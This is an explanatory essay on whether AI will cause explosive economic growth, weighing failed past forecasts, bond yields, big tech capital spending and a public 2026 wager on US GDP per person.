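For three decades the forecast looked good. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993. The table compares the formula's predictions with what happened.

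| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Annual growth, formula | Annual growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | about 2% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% | 0.9% |

The growth columns show that the theory failed much earlier than the population totals suggest. Growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed, while the formula required it to keep rising. The totals still matched in 1990 because the population had been above the formula's curve and took decades to fall below it. The growth rate is therefore a better test of a theory of accelerating growth, since the total can look right for a generation after the acceleration has stopped.

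Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula did leave this out, but the paper went on to propose cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much, according to Shendruk. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks he never believed in the date (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, 2026). In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth, and he thought that extrapolating from the past would fail for any system able to adapt.

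The episode is good evidence against trusting a curve just because it fits the data. Two thousand years of data and 30 years of apparently successful prediction didn't show that the link between more people and faster growth was breaking. The curve also didn't show where it would stop. Human populations can't double every six months, so something had to end the acceleration before 2026, and it ended when growth was only about 2 percent a year.

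The failure of von Foerster's forecast is weaker evidence against explosive growth from AI. The feedback he relied on broke because richer people had smaller families, and companies that grow richer have no similar reason to build fewer machines. Some other link could break instead, such as the one from more research to better technology, but a forecaster can't infer from von Foerster's failure whether that will happen at 5 percent growth or at 50 percent.

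### Claims about growth that have come due

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has influenced many AI company leaders, made one of the few older claims about technology and GDP that can now be checked. In a January 2001 essay, he argued that accelerating technology would let the US economy grow by more than 3.5 percent a year and that recessions would become short and shallow. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) compares these predictions with the record. From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The recession that began in late 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s.

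A generous grader could call Kurzweil's claim vague, because he had described what the economy was capable of. He left the key paragraph out of later reprints. In a 2024 book he acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, but argued that GDP misses the value of free digital services. He estimated that Americans get more than $1 trillion of value a year from social media, which earned only about $36 billion in advertising revenue.

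That defence accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. Actual growth averaged a little over 2 percent a year. At 3.5 percent, the economy would have been about a third larger by 2024, a difference of almost $10 trillion. Even if Kurzweil's figure for social media is right, free services would have to be worth roughly ten times that amount to close the gap.

FAI also revisits a test that the economist Arnold Kling set more than 20 years ago. Kling wrote that the United States could easily pay for its pension and health programmes if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its level when he was writing. That would have taken growth of over 8 percent a year. FAI gives output per person as about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 today, a rise of 60 percent, and the true rise is smaller because the two figures appear to use dollars of different years. Kling offered the fivefold increase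 as one of several possible futures, so it doesn't really count as a failed forecast.

Most of the other well-known claims can't be checked yet. FAI quotes two that had appeared by January 2026. Elon Musk expected double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon expected growth above 5 percent in 2027. In 2023 the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists how AI would affect world growth over the following decade, and 64 percent chose an increase to between 4 and 6 percent, although many added that they expected less.

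| Forecast | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | US growth above 3.5% a year | Failed: two years out of 23 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points more productivity growth a year for ten years after wide adoption | Not due, and no gain of that size so far |
| European economists, 2023 | World growth of 4–6% over a decade | Due in 2033, with growth still near 3% |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Productivity gain of about 0.7% in total over ten years | Due in 2034, possibly ahead of schedule |
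| Musk, by January 2026 | Double-digit US growth within 12 to 18 months | Due by mid-2027 |
| Roon, by January 2026 | US growth above 5% in 2027 | Due in early 2028 |
| Musk, May 2026 | Economy twice its size in five or six years | Due in 2031 or 2032 |

Goldman Sachs's forecast covers ten years that begin once AI adoption is widespread, which it isn't yet, so it would be unfair to judge the forecast as if the period had started in 2023. On that schedule, AI should have raised productivity by about 5 percent by now, but the inputs that Korinek and colleagues estimated for mid-2026 imply a gain of only 0.25 to 0.4 percent. The forecast could still prove right, but it is also hard to prove wrong because nobody has defined when the ten years start.

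The same estimate, though rough, fits poorly with Acemoglu's forecast, because a gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent is already between a third and a little over half of what he expected by 2034. Aghion and Bunel's rate of 0.68 points a year would have produced about 1.4 percent in the two years after they published it, so the early evidence falls between the two forecasts.

Musk's forecasts are inconsistent. His forecast that the economy will double in five or six years implies growth of 12 to 15 percent a year. He had also expected double-digit growth to begin by mid-2027, but by September 2026 he was forecasting 4 percent for that year.

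A single quarter of good growth would be weak evidence for any of these forecasts. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020 and found that an annualised rate of 5 percent would be within the normal range for 2027. A quarter at 10 percent would fall outside the model's 99 percent prediction interval, so it would be strong evidence of a change unless the economy was recovering from a slump.

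Many people who expected rapid AI progress, including Todd, also expected it to have little effect on GDP by 2026, and they were right. Sceptics predicted the same, so the GDP figures so far are evidence only against people who expected growth to take off immediately.

### What interest rates imply

Investors who expect explosive growth should act on that belief now, so market prices might reveal their expectations years before the growth appears in GDP. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are the best place to look. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Expecting AI to cause human extinction would also push rates up, because nobody would need savings after that, so a rise in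 rates could signal either belief.

Economists express the link between growth and interest rates with the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth of consumption per person

Here ρ measures people's impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an additional dollar half as much. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent, if people are certain of it, gives 31 percent.

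The actual rate is far below that. The 30-year yield on US inflation-protected bonds was 2.7 percent in May 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in the post that preceded their own paper, concluded from the low rates at the time that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

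But this form of the rule assumes that investors are sure about growth. Suppose they think there is some chance that growth will jump from 2 to 30 percent in ten years and stay there. With the same values of ρ and γ, the rate on a 30-year bond would be as follows.

| Chance that explosive growth starts in ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
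| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 21.1% |

A 20 percent chance of explosive growth adds less than one percentage point to the annual yield on a 30-year bond. If growth explodes, people will consume more than 200 times as much as today and hardly care about the bond. They will still buy it for the 80 percent chance of an ordinary future, so its price falls by only about 20 percent. Putting the average of the possible growth rates into the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 6.6 percent, which is much too high because people save for the futures in which they will need the money.

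Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth as nearly certain, but they are of little use for distinguishing between smaller probabilities. If the 30-year rate would be 2.5 percent without AI, today's 2.7 percent is consistent with investors seeing a 6 percent chance of explosive growth. If it would be 2 percent without AI, that chance rises to about 19 percent. Government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks all affect long-term rates, and nobody knows to within half a point what the rate would be without AI.

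The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. Chow and colleagues find that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term rates, using data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and forecasters' inflation expectations from 89. Earlier studies, which often used short-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If AI mainly brings new products, such as treatments that slow ageing, an extra dollar in 2045 could buy something more valuable than anything on sale today, and people might save for it.

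The most direct test so far contradicts the simple theory that bond yields should rise when AGI seems closer. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect AGI sooner.

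Read through a standard model, the average release lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by 0.05 points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure would add up to about 1.5 points, most of the economy's normal growth per person. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, under which investors could be expecting more growth even as yields fall:

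- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less, so the bond buyers save more.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save a large part of any extra income and put some of it into bonds.
- Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour this kind of explanation.

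The price of insurance against a US government default barely moved around the releases, which is some evidence against the last explanation. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which of the other explanations is right. Their result suggests that investors take AI's economic effects seriously, but a fall in rates after a new model comes out isn't enough to tell whether investors expect growth to speed up or slow down.

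Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that fast growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate investors use to discount them, so shares could rise or fall.

### What AI companies' investment implies

Spending on data centres shows what the people who decide on it believe. According to Wachter and Wachter, the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The companies' forecasts for 2026 add up to about $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

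They ask how productive AI must become to justify this investment. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the companies owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 the companies will have invested $2,452 billion. About $1,200 billion of that pays for the first year's replacements and raises the stock to about $1,670 billion, 2.7 times its old level. The rest pays for three more years of replacements. In the model, the most profitable stock rises in proportion to productivity, so the companies are investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold.

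This would add about $1.5 trillion to the sector's yearly output, or roughly 5 percent of US GDP by 2030. The gain is between the modest and substantial scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. It is far above Acemoglu's estimate but far short of explosive growth.

Wachter and Wachter get their higher figures by also assuming a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and the same again in 2030.

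| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% |

Additional GDP growth by 2030 ranges from 5 percentage points in the moderate scenario to 58 in the singularity scenario, though the paper's introduction gives about 40 for the latter. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent probabilities to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and did not derive them from the investment data, so those data support only the 5-point figure.

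Even that figure depends on the companies being right. Wachter and Wachter compare the risk of a bubble to the 1990s, when telecommunications firms laid far more optical fibre than customers needed. The companies may also be overinvesting because each hopes to win the whole market. But when Wachter and Wachter treated each firm as the only survivor, the implied rise in productivity still ranged from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending. Even if investment in 2027 only matched 2026, the implied rise would be 2.4-fold.

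The spending is also far too low to match what some company leaders describe. Wachter and Wachter interpret Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times the output their model projects for the AI sector at the end of 2027. Companies might be investing less than they would like because chips and power are scarce, but their budgets so far are consistent with a very large new industry and don't require a growth explosion.

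Their model also helps explain the low interest rates. It allows for decades of occasional large jumps in productivity, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people facing such an uncertain future want safe assets. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by three percentage points.

### The wager of August 2026

Few people have staked their own money on a specific growth rate. The clearest case is a bet that five people agreed publicly on X in August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033; otherwise, Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win.

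| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | Total | $240,000 |

The fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of winning is 60 ÷ 300, or 20 percent.

For the fast-growth side to win, output per person in some quarter must be at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter a year or more before. Using the earlier peak, rather than ordinary year-on-year growth, means that a normal recovery after a deep recession can't decide the bet. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and returned to 100 the next year, it would have grown by almost 18 percent in a year, but the fast-growth side would still need it to reach 115.

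The bettors also agreed that the population figure counts only human beings, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The payments rise with consumer prices, so inflation can't erode them. If a qualifying quarter appears early, say in 2030, the bet settles then. If none appears, the side betting against one wins in early 2034, when the government first publishes figures for the last quarter of 2033.

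Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* treats the wager as a sign of genuine disagreement and sides with Moll. The odds are an imperfect measure of what the bettors believe. Moll probably puts MacAskill's chance of winning below 20 percent and MacAskill probably puts it above, but MacAskill's figure could be 25 percent or 80. The bet also involves only five people who found each other on social media, so it lacks the many traders who would correct a bad price in a market.

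The break-even chance also depends on how much the winnings would be worth to the winners, which is the same problem that makes interest rates hard to interpret. If growth explodes, the winners may already be rich. If a dollar were then worth half as much to them, the $240,000 would count as $120,000, and they would break even at a 33 percent chance instead of 20 percent. Someone who expected AI to take their job and leave them poor might value the money twice as much, and would break even at 11 percent. Nobody could collect after a catastrophe that killed the bettors. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other large-scale risks, so their value to him depends on how useful such donations would still be once growth had taken off.

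The bettors also put no money aside in advance, so they avoid locking up cash for seven years, but the winners must trust the losers to pay. Some participants may value public attention more than a few thousand dollars.

The bet is also narrower than the question of whether AI will transform the economy. Moll and Ho would win even if growth of 10 percent a year from 2030 to 2033 made Americans 46 percent richer in four years, faster than any rich country has managed. They would also win if AGI arrived in 2032 and growth reached 30 percent in 2035.
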